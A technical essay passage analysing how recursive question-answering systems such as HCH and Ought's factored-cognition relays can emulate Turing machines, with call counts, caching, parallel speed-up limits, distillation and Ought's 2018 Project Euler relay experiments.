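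Neither Ought nor Christiano gives a figure for the extra calls. If the inner tree needs m calls to choose one action, T steps take 2mT calls instead of T, because each step has two actions, a view and a message. This leaves out the replies that pass the answer back. The workers in the inner tree have to find the state and the symbol, look up the rule and compose the next question, so m is unlikely to be very small. If m is 10, the 1,000-step machine takes 20,000 calls. At ten seconds each, in sequence, that is more than 55 hours instead of less than three. Some of the calls in the inner tree could run in parallel, but the tree has to choose each action before the system can carry it out.

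### Agents with different kinds of memory

Viriyasuthee proves how the kind of memory affects agentic systems, in which a language model chooses its own actions with little supervision. The memory is a graph of nodes, each with a goal and a response. The agent looks at one node and a limited number of its neighbours. It can create a node, or write a response and move to a neighbour, or stop. The agent remembers nothing between actions, and the lists of possible goals and responses are finite.

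If the agent can rewrite responses, it can emulate any Turing machine while seeing only two neighbouring nodes at a time. The tape is a doubly linked list, much like Ought's, and the emulation works because the agent can overwrite its nodes. At each step, the agent writes into the current node the new symbol, the machine's next state and the direction to move. It then moves in that direction and, because it has no memory, has to read the state from the node it just left.

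The direction mark shows which neighbour that is. If the head last left a cell by moving left, it must have come back from the left. At the start of step 6 of the example machine, the head is at cell −1, which it last left by moving left in step 4. The agent therefore looks in cell −2, finds state B there, reads the 1 under the head and halts.

Viriyasuthee argues that the freedom to rewrite any node in such memory creates so many possible situations that a good policy becomes hard to learn, and that rewriting destroys the record of which action led to which. Agents that only move forward, opening sub-tasks and reporting back from them, avoid both problems but have no more power than a pushdown automaton. The paper shows that they regain the full power of a Turing machine if they can also look up their past results.

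The store tags every node, and the agent can retrieve the latest response with a given tag. In the proof, the tag is the number of a tape cell. To move right, the agent opens a sub-task with the next number and retrieves the latest symbol for that cell. To move left, it completes the current sub-task, which records the symbol, and returns to the parent task, where it finds the symbol for the cell on the left. The open sub-tasks hold the tape to the left of the head, as the left list does on the two-list tape, and the record of past results holds the tape to the right. The agent never needs to read more than four neighbouring nodes.

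The proof needs an unlimited supply of tags, and the store has to keep track of the current one. The agent does not have to read the tags, so its context stays finite, as it does with opaque pointers. If the number of tags were finite, the agent could write all the tagged results into a single response, and the lookups would add no computational power. Viriyasuthee argues that this limits common retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents with a query that depends only on the model's current context.

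The kind of memory also affects how much work the agent does. Viriyasuthee considers N tasks, each of which needs the results of all the earlier ones, and assumes that the agent can't pack a growing list of results into one response:

| Memory | Equivalent machine | Growth of the work for N tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed context only | finite automaton | impossible in general |
| Sub-tasks that report back | pushdown automaton | 2^N |
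| Sub-tasks and lookup by tag | Turing machine | N² log N |
| Nodes that the agent can rewrite | Turing machine | N² |

Without lookup, the agent must repeat earlier tasks every time it needs their results. With 20 tasks and 190 dependencies, it needs at least 2^19 = 524,288 operations. The paper illustrates the saving with the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. To find the fifth by working backwards, an agent without lookup makes nine evaluations, because it works out the third number twice and the second three times. With lookup, it works out each of the five numbers only once.

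These proofs use rules that Viriyasuthee wrote by hand, so they don't show how reliably a trained model would follow them. The limits also apply only to agents with exactly the memory described. Viriyasuthee classes ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, with the forward-only agents that are less powerful than a Turing machine. But a ReAct agent whose tools let it save, overwrite and reopen files does have a store, and it can use as much of that store as it can name within its context.

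## Proof by construction: asking what one tape cell held at one time

Reasoners can also emulate a machine without a store or passing on the tape. Each question is about one small fact of the run, such as the symbol under the head after five steps, and the reasoner works it out from a few facts about the previous step. Hubinger used this method in July 2020 to extend his result on weak HCH to exponentially long runs. The questions stay short even when the tape is enormous, but the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of steps unless the answers are cached.

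### Two kinds of question

Let p be the problem, and let time i be the moment after the machine's i-th step. Hubinger writes p:i for the question "What are the state and the symbol under the head at time i?" and p:i:j for "What symbol is j cells from the head at time i?", where a negative j means cells to the left. For the six-step machine, p:3:−1 is the question "What symbol is just to the left of the head after three steps?"

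A reasoner who receives p:i, which asks for the state and the symbol under the head at time i, asks three questions about time i−1. The answer to p:i−1 gives the old state and symbol, which determine the rule. The answers to p:i−1:−1 and p:i−1:1 give the symbols on either side of the head. The rule gives the new state and the direction of the move, and the symbol on that side becomes the new symbol under the head.

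A reasoner who receives p:i:j first asks p:i−1 to find out which way the head moved. If the head moved by h cells, where h is −1, 0 or 1, the cell now j cells away was j + h cells away before the move, so the reasoner asks p:i−1:j+h and returns the answer. This does not work for the cell the head was on, because the machine has just written to it. At time 0, reasoners answer both kinds of question from the starting configuration.

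In Hubinger's proof, the reasoner who receives only p computes a number of steps within which the machine is certain to have halted, asks for the state at that time and returns the verdict. The machine doesn't change after it halts, so asking about any later time would give the same answer. Hubinger first used these questions in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, for a different proposal, in which a model predicts what a human will conclude after hearing an adversary's argument. There the adversary names a time at which the machine has halted, and the human only has to check it.

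### Why the questions stay short

Apart from the problem statement, a question contains at most two numbers, a time and a distance. The time never exceeds T. The distance starts at one cell and changes by at most one each time the questions go back a step, so it never exceeds T either. Each number needs about log T digits. For a run of a billion steps, ten digits per number are enough, while the tape could be up to a billion cells long.

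A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can use exponentially many cells, which no polynomial-length message can list. But an exponentially large number has only polynomially many digits, so a person can still read and write the time step and the cell's distance along the tape.

With a fixed context limit, the method is still not Turing-complete, because the time and the distance eventually have too many digits to fit. However, adding one digit to each allows a run ten times as long, whereas adding one symbol to a message that holds the whole tape allows only one more cell.

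The system as a whole may need a lot of memory even though each question is short. While a reasoner works on time 0, the callers for times 1 to T are all waiting, and their unfinished work has to be stored somewhere. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) distinguishes the length of the longest single context from the total length of all the open ones. Its theorem, which uses a similar recursion for language models that call themselves, keeps the longest context small but puts no limit on the total.

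### The cell that the head has just left

Hubinger's printed rule for p:i:j contains an error. When j + h is 0, the question is about the cell the head was on before the last step. The reasoner should return the symbol the machine wrote there in that step, but the printed rule has it return the symbol from p:i−1, which is the one the machine read.

In the six-step machine, this goes wrong at the second step. The head moves left to cell 0, where the machine wrote a 1 in step 1. To find the symbol there, the reasoner asks p:1:−1. Under the printed rule the answer is the 0 from before the write, so the machine appears to be in state A reading 0 when it should be reading 1. It then moves right instead of left, finds another 0 where it had written a 1, and moves back and forth between the two cells forever.

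The problem affects other machines too. The printed rule has no clause that returns a written symbol, so every answer about a symbol traces back to the starting tape. The reasoners would be emulating a machine that cannot read what it has written, which is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

The correction costs nothing. The reasoner already knows the old state and symbol, so the rule table gives the written symbol:

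- Ask p:i−1 and look up the rule for that state and symbol, which gives a written symbol w and a move h.
- If j + h = 0, return w.
- Otherwise, ask p:i−1:j+h and return the answer.

Yang and colleagues' version has the correct clause, which returns the symbol written in the previous step, and it puts the input on the tape at time 0. Hubinger's printed rules return a blank for every cell at time 0. This is right for the six-step machine, but a machine with an input would have nothing to read. Every question includes the problem statement, so the reasoner at time 0 can copy the symbol from there.

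The table shows a rerun of the six-step machine. The second and third columns follow the corrected rule, and the last column gives the result under the printed rule.

| Time | Neighbour needed | Source of its symbol | Corrected answer to p:i | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | starting tape | A, 0 | A, 0 |
| 1 | p:0:1 | starting tape | B, 0 | B, 0 |
| 2 | p:1:−1 | written in step 1 | A, 1 | A, 0 |
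| 3 | p:2:−1 | starting tape | B, 0 | B, 0 |
| 4 | p:3:−1 | starting tape | A, 0 | A, 0 |
| 5 | p:4:1 | written in step 4 | B, 1 | B, 0 |
| 6 | p:5:1 | written in step 3 | halt, 1 | A, 0 |

Finding the last neighbour takes three reasoners. The first receives p:5:1 and learns from p:4 that the head moved right in step 5, so the cell was two cells away at time 4, and it asks p:4:2. The second learns from p:3 that the head moved left in step 4, and asks p:3:1. The third learns from p:2 that the machine was in state A reading 1 and then moved left, so this is the cell the head had just left. The rule for that step writes a 1, so the reasoner returns 1.

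The correctness proof is by induction on time. The answers about time 0 are right because they come from the starting configuration. If all the answers about time i−1 are right, then each answer about time i is right, because the reasoner applies one rule to correct facts. Hubinger left this induction out of his first proof as straightforward but tedious, and his follow-up refers back to that proof. Working through the induction with the clause as printed would have revealed the mistake at time 1.

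Unlike the earlier constructions, this one gives well-defined answers even for a machine that never halts. Each question leads only to questions about earlier times, so the chain always ends at time 0.

### The number of calls without a cache

Let C(i) be the number of calls needed to answer p:i, including the call itself, and let D(i) be the largest number needed for any question p:i:j. A reasoner who receives p:i asks one question of the first kind and two of the second. A reasoner who receives p:i:j asks one of the first kind and at most one of the second. Therefore:

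C(i) = 1 + C(i−1) + 2D(i−1)

D(i) ≤ 1 + C(i−1) + D(i−1)

C(0) = D(0) = 1

Taking D at its upper limit gives these numbers:

| Time i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(i) | 1 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 69 | 168 | 407 |
| D(i) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 49 | 119 | 288 |

The six-step machine thus takes up to 407 calls, compared with six when each reasoner passes on the whole tape. Under the corrected rule it actually takes 274, because some questions end early at a cell the head has just left.

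Each further step multiplies the number of calls by about 1 + √2, or 2.41. A run of 20 steps takes up to 93 million calls, and one of 1,000 steps up to about 10^383. Nearly all of these calls repeat earlier ones. In the six-step machine, for example, the reasoner at time 6 and the two reasoners that answer its neighbour questions all need the state at an earlier time, and each starts a new tree of questions to find it.

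The bound on the number of calls also depends on the time limit. If the person who receives p can only be sure that the machine halts within eight steps, the bound rises from 407 to 2,377, even though the last two steps change nothing.

A reasoner would make fewer calls if it waited for the answer to p:i−1 before asking about the neighbouring cells. It could then use the rule to work out which neighbour the head moved to, and ask only about that one. Each step would at most double the number of calls and add one, so six steps would take up to 127 calls.

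Yang and colleagues number the cells from a fixed origin instead of measuring distances from the head. This makes the questions easier to understand, but reasoners have to work out the head's position by another recursion. The paper gives an upper bound on the order of 4^T calls. For the six-step machine, its recurrences give up to 3,691 calls just to find the state after the sixth step.

### The effect of a cache

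A cache greatly reduces these numbers because few of the questions are distinct. At time i there is one question about the state and the symbol under the head, and at most one for each other distance from −(T−i) to T−i. Summing over all times gives at most (T+1)² distinct questions, or 49 for six steps. The actual run of the six-step machine involves 29.

The reasoners also never ask about cells more than one beyond those the head visits, so there are at most (T+1)(S+2) distinct questions. For the machine that runs for 1,000 steps on 500 cells, the limit is about half a million calls, still some 500 times as many as in the chains that pass on the whole tape or pointers to it. At ten seconds a call, making that many calls would take one reasoner 58 days.

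The cached answers form a grid with one row for each time and one column for each cell. Each row contains the whole configuration at that time, although no reasoner ever holds the whole tape. The cached version is therefore whole-tape chaining with a separate call for every cell. Once a row is complete, the system can delete the row before it, leaving little more than the current tape in the cache.

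Even with the cache, the depth grows in proportion to T. No reasoner can answer p:6 without the answer to p:5, which in turn needs the answer to p:4, and so on back to p:0. That makes seven calls in a row, or T + 1 in general. To reach this minimum, the system has to fill in the grid from time 0 upwards, asking every question that might come up before anyone needs the answer. If the reasoners ask only when they need to, the wait can be longer, because a reasoner that receives p:i:j has to learn which way the head moved before asking about the correct cell.

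Filling in the grid this way takes 1,001 rounds for a 1,000-step machine. At ten seconds a round, that is two hours and 47 minutes, the same as for a chain of single calls, but the first round uses up to 2,001 reasoners at once.

### The most that short messages can do

The cache also explains why no cleverer scheme with plain-text messages can go much further. If each question and the notes a reasoner makes while answering it must fit into L symbols, the number of different questions is at most exponential in L. A single computer could therefore answer each one once and keep the results in a table.

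Yang and colleagues prove a general upper bound for systems that call language models and tools in any order. If each part of the system works within L symbols and each model or tool responds in exponential time or less, the system can decide only problems that a Turing machine solves in time exponential in L. The cell-by-cell recursion already reaches this limit, so Hubinger's result for weak HCH is the best possible. Going beyond it takes something like pointers to data outside the messages.

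The paper also shows that if calls can nest only to a constant depth, the system can decide no more than a Turing machine whose tape is about as long as the context. Summarising models already achieve this, as does passing the whole tape from call to call in a loop. The cell-by-cell method is more powerful because its calls can nest as deeply as the run is long.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published the underlying theorem in 1981, in a paper on alternating Turing machines. An alternating machine can split into branches at any step. At some splits it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all of them do. They showed that an alternating machine with S cells of tape can decide exactly what an ordinary machine can decide in time exponential in S.

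The usual proof is close to Hubinger's recursion. To check a claim about one cell at time i, the alternating machine guesses the relevant facts about time i−1, then checks each fact in a separate branch. The proof does not count these branches, and the proof about weak HCH leaves out the total computation in the same way.

### An optimal model in place of the tree

In Hubinger's proof, a perfectly trained model, M, replaces the tree, so nobody makes the 407 calls, or even the 29. Every possible question has some chance of coming up during training, and M's loss is lowest when it answers each one exactly as the human would with M's help.

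At that optimum, M answers questions about time 0 correctly because the human can answer them unaided. It answers questions about time 1 correctly because the human would do so using M's answers about time 0, and the same reasoning extends to every later time. The human who receives p then asks M a single question and reports the answer. For the 1,000-step machine, that one question replaces up to 10^383 calls.

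A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that nobody could build such a model. In practice, physical machines can solve only problems that take polynomial time. HCH and similar proposals would solve harder problems at their optimum, so no real machine can reach it. The arguments that these proposals are safe are about the optimal model's behaviour, so they would not cover any system that people could train.

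Another comment pointed out that Hubinger's human takes only polynomial time because each question to M counts as a single step, however hard it is to answer.

The commenter's argument concerned problems that need a polynomial amount of tape and relied on the unproven assumption that some of these take more than polynomial time. Hubinger's stronger theorem does not need that assumption. Mathematicians have proved that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time solution, so no model that runs in polynomial time can be optimal on all of them.

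Another reader replied that computers run programs for such problems all the time, but that the programs take too long when the input is large. The reply is fair for small cases, since any laptop can run the six-step machine. But the proof matters because it covers inputs of every size, and the commenter had meant machines that are usable in practice.

Hubinger conceded most of this. He agreed with a reader's summary that the model might need an intractable amount of computation, and that the proofs are about which problems a proposal can solve at the optimum, whatever the resources. He had not meant that the model itself runs in polynomial time, and he edited the post to make this clearer. He described the proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful the proposals are in theory. He also accepted that arguments about the optimal model do not necessarily apply to real ones,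 but did not think this was necessarily bad news. He thought it meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum.

In the cell-by-cell recursion, the final answer for the six-step machine depends on 20 different answers, seven about the state and 13 about single cells. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right about 82% of the time. A whole-tape chain needs only six correct answers and would succeed about 94% of the time at the same rate, though each of its answers is longer.

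Training does not necessarily correct the errors either. The model learns to predict the human's answer about time i, which relies on the model's own answers about time i−1. If one of those is wrong, the human will usually pass the error on, and the model will learn it. The human cannot notice the error, because a wrong 0 looks the same as a correct one.

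## Proofs about time: whether parallel calls can shorten a serial computation

In every construction so far, a run of T steps needs about T calls in sequence, or T/k if each reasoner executes k steps. To finish sooner, some reasoners have to start on later parts of the run before the earlier parts are finished. They can do this by trying every possible result of the earlier parts, one of which will be right.

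### Trying every midpoint

Walter Savitch used this idea in 1970 to prove a theorem about memory. *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003), a blog post that teaches the proof, builds it around a subroutine that checks whether one configuration can reach another. The question for a reasoner is whether configuration C leads to configuration D in exactly 2^k steps, where k is now the number of halvings. It halves the run as in the proof for Cai and Furst's relays, asking for every possible midpoint M whether C leads to M and M leads to D in 2^(k−1) steps each. It answers yes if both hold for some M. When k is 0, it checks the single step against the rule table.

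For example, the starting configuration of the six-step machine leads in four steps to state A, with the head at cell −2 and the tape 0111. To check this, a reasoner tries all 128 configurations as midpoints. Only state A with the head at cell 0 and the tape 0011 passes both checks, and this is the machine's configuration after step 2. In a chain, whoever executes step 3 has to wait for that configuration. Here the question already contains it, so other reasoners can check both halves at once.

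Savitch studied machines whose rules allow several moves at some steps. Such a machine reaches D if any sequence of allowed moves gets there. There may be far too many sequences to try one after another in a small memory. The recursion stores only three configurations per level. The number of levels is at most about the logarithm of the number of configurations, and that logarithm is roughly S, so an ordinary machine can do the search with about S² cells. If a machine has only one possible move at each step, the run itself needs only S cells, so the recursion saves no memory and only changes which calls have to wait for others.

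A machine with two states and a tape of 10 binary cells has 2 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 configurations. Finding its configuration after 1,024 = 2¹⁰ steps takes ten halvings. Each question leads to two smaller ones for each configuration, or 40,960 in all, so at the bottom level the reasoners make 40,960¹⁰ calls, or about 10^46, while the chain makes 1,024.

The depth is much lower. A reasoner with a short context can't collect 20,480 pairs of answers, so suppose that each one combines only two answers. The first reasoner splits the list of midpoints in half and asks one reasoner to search each half, and those reasoners split their lists in turn. Fifteen levels reach single midpoints, and a sixteenth asks about the two halves of the run. Ten halvings of the run therefore take 160 levels, plus a final check of the rule table. At ten seconds a call, this takes about 27 minutes, while the chain takes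 two hours and 51 minutes.

A cache reduces the 10^46 calls to at most about 2 × 10^14, because there are only about 420 million different pairs of configurations to ask about for each length of run. Nearly all of these pairs are useless, because the reasoners ask about all 20,480 possible destinations although each configuration leads to exactly one in 512 steps.

### A table of jumps

Recording where each configuration leads takes less work. In the first round, 20,480 reasoners each take one configuration, apply one rule and write the result in a shared table. A configuration that has halted is recorded as leading to itself, and one that would push the head off the ten cells gets a special mark. In the second round, each reasoner looks up where its configuration leads, then where that one leads, which gives the configuration two steps later. Each further round doubles the number of steps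 covered.

For the six-step machine, the two-step entry for the starting configuration is state A at cell 0 with the tape 0011. The two-step entry for that configuration is state A at cell −2 with the tape 0111, so this is also the four-step entry for the start. A third two-step entry gives the halted machine.

In the 10-cell example, ten rounds of doubling take 204,800 calls. The one-step table adds 20,480 calls and one round, so the depth is 11 and the answer arrives in under two minutes. The reasoners do 220 times as much work as the chain, with 20,480 of them active at once.

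The saving depends on filling in the whole table in advance. A reasoner that asked only for the entries it needed would have to finish the first jump before it knew which second jump to ask about. The same would be true at every level below, so the depth would again be 1,024. The run visits at most 1,025 configurations, so at least 19,455 of the entries in each round are for configurations it never reaches.

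### What happens on a longer tape

Each extra cell more than doubles the number of configurations. The table keeps the run at 1,024 steps and lengthens the tape:

| Tape cells | Configurations | Depth of the midpoint recursion | Calls for ten rounds of jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,480 | 160 | 204,800 |
| 20 | 4.2 × 10^7 | 270 | 4.2 × 10^8 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 1,090 | 2.5 × 10^33 |
| 500 | 3.3 × 10^153 | 5,110 | 3.3 × 10^154 |

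The jump table still needs only about ten rounds on 500 cells, but it requires more calls than anyone could make. The midpoint recursion needs one more level to search the midpoints each time the list of midpoints doubles, so its depth grows in proportion to the tape length. From 94 cells on, that depth exceeds the 1,024 calls of the plain chain. The recursion is shorter than the chain only when the run is very long compared with the tape. Each question also contains two whole configurations, so the context limit restricts the tape length just as it does when reasoners pass the whole tape along.

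The 10-cell example was favourable because its tape is only as long as the logarithm of its running time. Whenever that holds, the number of configurations is polynomial in T, and the jump table turns a run of T steps into about log T rounds with a polynomial number of calls. One such real task is checking whether a list of a million digits contains an even number of 1s, since a person reading from left to right has to remember only "even" or "odd". Reasoners can therefore take short stretches of the list, report whether each stretch flips the answer, and combine the reports in pairs, which takes about 20 rounds.

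### Cutting the run into blocks

Most computations use far more memory than that. A separate line of work has studied how their steps depend on one another, originally to find out how little memory they need. *On Time Versus Space* (Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant, 1977) cuts each tape into blocks and the run into time segments of the same length. A run of a million steps would have blocks of 10,000 cells and 100 segments of 10,000 steps. The paper first modifies the machine so that heads change blocks only between segments, which slows it down by at most a constant factor. Each head then stays inside a single block during each segment.

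The outcome of a segment therefore depends on at most two earlier segments for a one-tape machine and at most four for a three-tape machine. The previous segment supplies the state and the head positions. For each tape, the most recent earlier segment that worked on the same block supplies the symbols in it.

Hopcroft and colleagues modeled memory use as a game on a graph. Each segment is a point, with arrows coming in from the segments it depends on, and a pebble on a point means that the segment's outcome is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a point when all the points it depends on have pebbles, and may remove a pebble at any time, but has to recompute a removed outcome to use it again. Hopcroft and colleagues proved that n points never need more than about n/log n pebbles, so a run of T steps fits into about T/log T cells of memory. According to *New Wine into Old Wineskins*, a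 survey of such games, using this few pebbles increases the number of moves, and so the running time, exponentially. Some graphs need about n/log n pebbles, so this game can't lead to a better bound.

*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) made the first improvement on T/log T for machines with several tapes, proving that about √(T log T) cells are enough. It replaces the pebble game with a tree. The last segment is the root, its children are the segments it depends on, and so on down to the starting configuration. The same segment can appear many times in the tree. If each segment has length w, the tree is about T/w levels high and each node's value takes about w bits. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way stores a value or two at every level, which takes about w × T/w = T bits and so saves no space.

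Williams used an algorithm that James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found for evaluating such trees. It reuses one workspace of about w bits at every level and keeps only about log w bits for each node on the path it is exploring. The total memory is about w + (T/w) log w, whereas the obvious method multiplies w by the number of levels, T/w. The sum is smallest when w is about √(T log T). For a million steps, ignoring constant factors, this gives about 4,500 cells, compared with about 50,000 for the pebble game. For a single-tape machine, such as the six-step machine, the theorem gives no improvement, because John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman achieved √T in 1968.

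The tree algorithm does not reduce the elapsed time. It computes the same segments repeatedly, and at each node it evaluates an algebraic extension of the segment's function, which takes time exponential in w, the number of steps per segment. With segments of 4,500 steps, that exponent is in the thousands. Reasoners who evaluated the tree in parallel would avoid some of the repetition, but each segment depends on the one before it, so the longest path still goes through all T/w segments and contains all T steps.

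The midpoint recursion could in principle turn savings in memory into savings in time, because it converts a computation on S cells into a parallel one with a depth of about S². Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation*, showed in general how memory on an ordinary machine corresponds to time on an alternating machine, whose branches run in parallel. Applied to Williams's simulation, the recursion gives a depth of about T log T. For a million steps that is 20 million levels, which is worse than running the machine. But if someone could reduce the memory even slightly, from T^(1/2) to T^(1/2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero, the recursion would give a depth of T^(1−2ε), a large parallel speed-up for long computations. Williams lists the existence of any such speed-up as an open question.

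### How much speed-up is known

The best general result is far weaker. *Circuit Size is Nonlinear in Depth* (Valiant and Paterson, 1975) showed that any circuit with s gates has an equivalent of depth about s/log s. In 1985 Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that an alternating machine can do T steps of ordinary computation in time T/log T, which Williams still gave as the best known bound forty years later. Both constructions may need exponentially many processors. For a million steps, log T is about 20, so the speedup is only about 20-fold. Executing twenty steps in each call gives the same speedup with fewer calls.

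With a polynomial number of processors, even this gain disappears. Williams wrote in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, first presented in 2005, that no known simulation of this kind achieved more than a constant speed-up. He then reached depth T/log T with polynomially many gates by allowing OR gates with any number of inputs. A reasoner with a short context can't act as such a gate, so combining a polynomial number of yes-or-no answers takes about log T levels of reasoners, which brings the depth back to about T. Williams conjectured that a better construction would give depth T/log log T with ordinary gates, which for a million steps would be a speed-up by a factor of about four.

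Nobody has proved that a large speed-up is impossible. The question is part of one of the main open problems in the theory of computation, whether P equals NC. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time polynomial in the input length. NC contains those that polynomially many processors can solve in time polynomial in the logarithm of that length. Most theorists believe that P is larger. Emulation is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, because every other problem in P translates easily into the question "Does this machine accept this input within T steps?", with T polynomial in the input length. If reasoners could answer that question for every machine with a polynomial number of calls and depth polynomial in log T, P would equal NC.

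In lecture slides on parallel computation, Bruda (2023) describes P-complete problems as inherently sequential unless all problems in P can be solved with very little memory, and infers that parallel machines will do no better on them than serial ones. The argument doesn't support that strong a conclusion. Cutting a million rounds to a thousand would not put a problem in NC, but it would greatly shorten the wait for an answer. If P differs from NC, as is believed, very shallow emulation is impossible, but the T^(1−ε) that Williams asks about remains open.

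Repeated squaring is a more specific candidate for a computation with no parallel shortcut. It starts with a number x, squares it, takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N, and does this T times. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996 for time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has done all T squarings. Several processors can share the arithmetic of one squaring, but nobody knows how to start the next one before the last has finished. A jump table would need an entry for every possible remainder, which is too many to store when N has hundreds of digits.

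The case N = 77 with x = 2 shows what a shortcut would look like. Repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find the thousandth result without computing the first 999. A thousand squarings raise 2 to the power 2^1000. Modulo 77, only the remainder of the exponent after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters, and a few multiplications show that this remainder is 16. The result is therefore 2^16 modulo 77, which is 9. Whoever makes a puzzle picks the two prime factors and can use this shortcut, while everyone else sees only N. We have to assume that no other shortcut exists, and this assumption is false if P equals NC, at least when T is polynomial in the length of N.

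### Training a model to skip the steps

Christiano's plan to train a model to stand in for HCH is an example of distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce what a slower system works out over many calls. If a model could learn to give the final answer of a long emulation directly, the waiting time would disappear.

A model might learn to predict many steps at once by repeated doubling. The first model learns to execute a single step. Calling it twice gives two steps, and the next model learns to predict that result in one call. After ten such rounds, a model gives the configuration 1,024 steps later. This is the jump table again, stored in the model's weights instead of the cache. On 10 cells, the final table has 20,480 entries of 15 bits each, or about 38 kilobytes, which a large model could memorise. On 30 cells it takes up about 290 gigabytes, and on 40 cells about 500 terabytes.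 On longer tapes, the model has to find a rule that computes a much later configuration in far fewer operations than the run itself.

A model that answers at once passes the question through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a lot of arithmetic in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. A single pass is therefore a shallow parallel computation, and the limits on parallel speed-up apply to it. If for every input length there were a model of polynomial size, with few layers, that correctly emulated every machine for a polynomial number of steps, then every problem in P would have shallow circuits. This would not quite prove that P equals NC, because the usual definition of NC also requires an efficient procedure for writing the circuits down, and training might take any amount of time to find the weights. Theorists doubt that such circuits exist even without that requirement.

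The depth argument also applies to problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, whereas the earlier objection to Hubinger's optimal model concerned only problems that take too long for any practical machine. A model might do more arithmetic in one pass than the whole emulation requires and still fail, because it can't do that arithmetic in the right order.

Many computations have an easy shortcut. The six-step machine on a blank tape always leaves four 1s, so a model only needs to remember that result. A machine that moves along its tape, changing each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0, takes as many steps as there are cells, but each final symbol depends on only one starting symbol, so a single layer could produce them all. Tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even has a shallow parallel solution, as does any other task that needs very little working memory. No theorem about circuits settles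 whether training finds these solutions. Training also requires running the computation often enough to supply correct examples.

P-completeness is limited evidence against distillation because it concerns the worst case over all machines and inputs, while a trained model only has to do well on the questions people actually ask, many of which may have regularities it can exploit. Repeated squaring is a better test, because the assumption behind time-lock puzzles is that randomly chosen inputs are hard. If the assumption is right, a model trained on any number of solved examples for a given N would still fail on a new x, unless it had in effect learned the factors of N. Scrambling functions that feed each output into the next input, as many cryptographic systems do, are probably as hard to distill.

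A model can write out the intermediate steps before it answers, but it then needs about T sequential tokens, so the depth doesn't change. Distillation replaces a slow call to a person with a fast call to a model, which can greatly reduce waiting time without skipping any steps.

Checking a run is much easier to do in parallel than producing it. Given a complete record of 1,024 steps, 1,024 reasoners can each check one step at the same time, and ten more rounds combine their results in pairs. At ten seconds a round, this takes under two minutes. A distilled model that can't be trusted with the final answer could still save time by guessing intermediate configurations. If it guesses nine, spaced evenly through the run, ten groups of reasoners can start at once, each executing about 103 steps and comparing its result with the next guess. If all the guesses are right, the answer arrives in about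 17 minutes instead of two hours and 51 minutes. After a wrong guess, the reasoners have to continue from the true configuration until it matches a later guess, and if every guess is wrong, they take at least as long as the serial chain. With repeated squaring, the guesses would almost always be wrong, since a model that could produce the number halfway through would already have a shortcut.

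## Experiments with people who work in relay

The timings so far assume that a reasoner reads a question, executes a step and writes the answer in ten seconds. When people do the work, handing it over also takes time, and an experiment that Ought ran in 2018 shows where some of that time goes. Programmers took ten-minute turns at a mathematical puzzle, each starting from what the previous one had left. Ought wanted to learn about factored cognition, which its *Factored Cognition* describes as reasoning that people or machines break into many small and mostly independent tasks.

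### Ten minutes at a problem

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes the relay games that Ben Goldhaber organised that autumn. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the problem, and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. The next player got the notes and code, and another ten minutes. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

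In all, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work. (A later count by the organisers gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours.) They solved four of the problems. The organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent about 70 minutes per problem on average, and most still had no answer.

The one-in-ten figure makes the relay look worse than it was, though. Fifteen of the 40 problems got fewer than five attempts, so at most 40 minutes of work, and many people working alone would not have had an answer by then either. Ought also found that players differed greatly in skill and that some could not have solved these problems in any format. Nobody gave the same problems to comparable people working alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much slower the relay is. The organisers concluded that, for inexperienced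 players, the relay was probably less efficient than one person, but they thought practised teams might do better.

On a problem called Prize Strings, the players built on each other's work and had the answer within three attempts. Thirteen attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which the website counts as wrong. The longest relay, on Pandigital Step Numbers, took 41 players and nearly seven hours. The task is to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program kept a list of the digits a number had used so far, but one faulty line marked the first digit as unused, and the line was still there when the last player finished. A program with this fault misses 9876543210, for example, because its 9 appears only at the start.

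### What the players did with their notes

Notes meant to save the next player time often slowed them down. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes, and the player could not restate the problem for whoever came next. The same player got furthest when the notes contained a definite task. For example, one problem needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

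The players invented conventions as they played, such as putting labels in square brackets and striking out passages, so that later players could see what to skip. On another problem, some spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Ought listed the habits that seemed to help: using part of a turn to plan the next one, writing tests for parts of the program, and keeping a list of tasks that showed which were ready to start. Most people needed several games to get a feel for this, because the obvious way to play is to make as much progress as possible oneself. Afterward, Goldhaber wanted notes that hide their details until someone opens them, as a pointer does.

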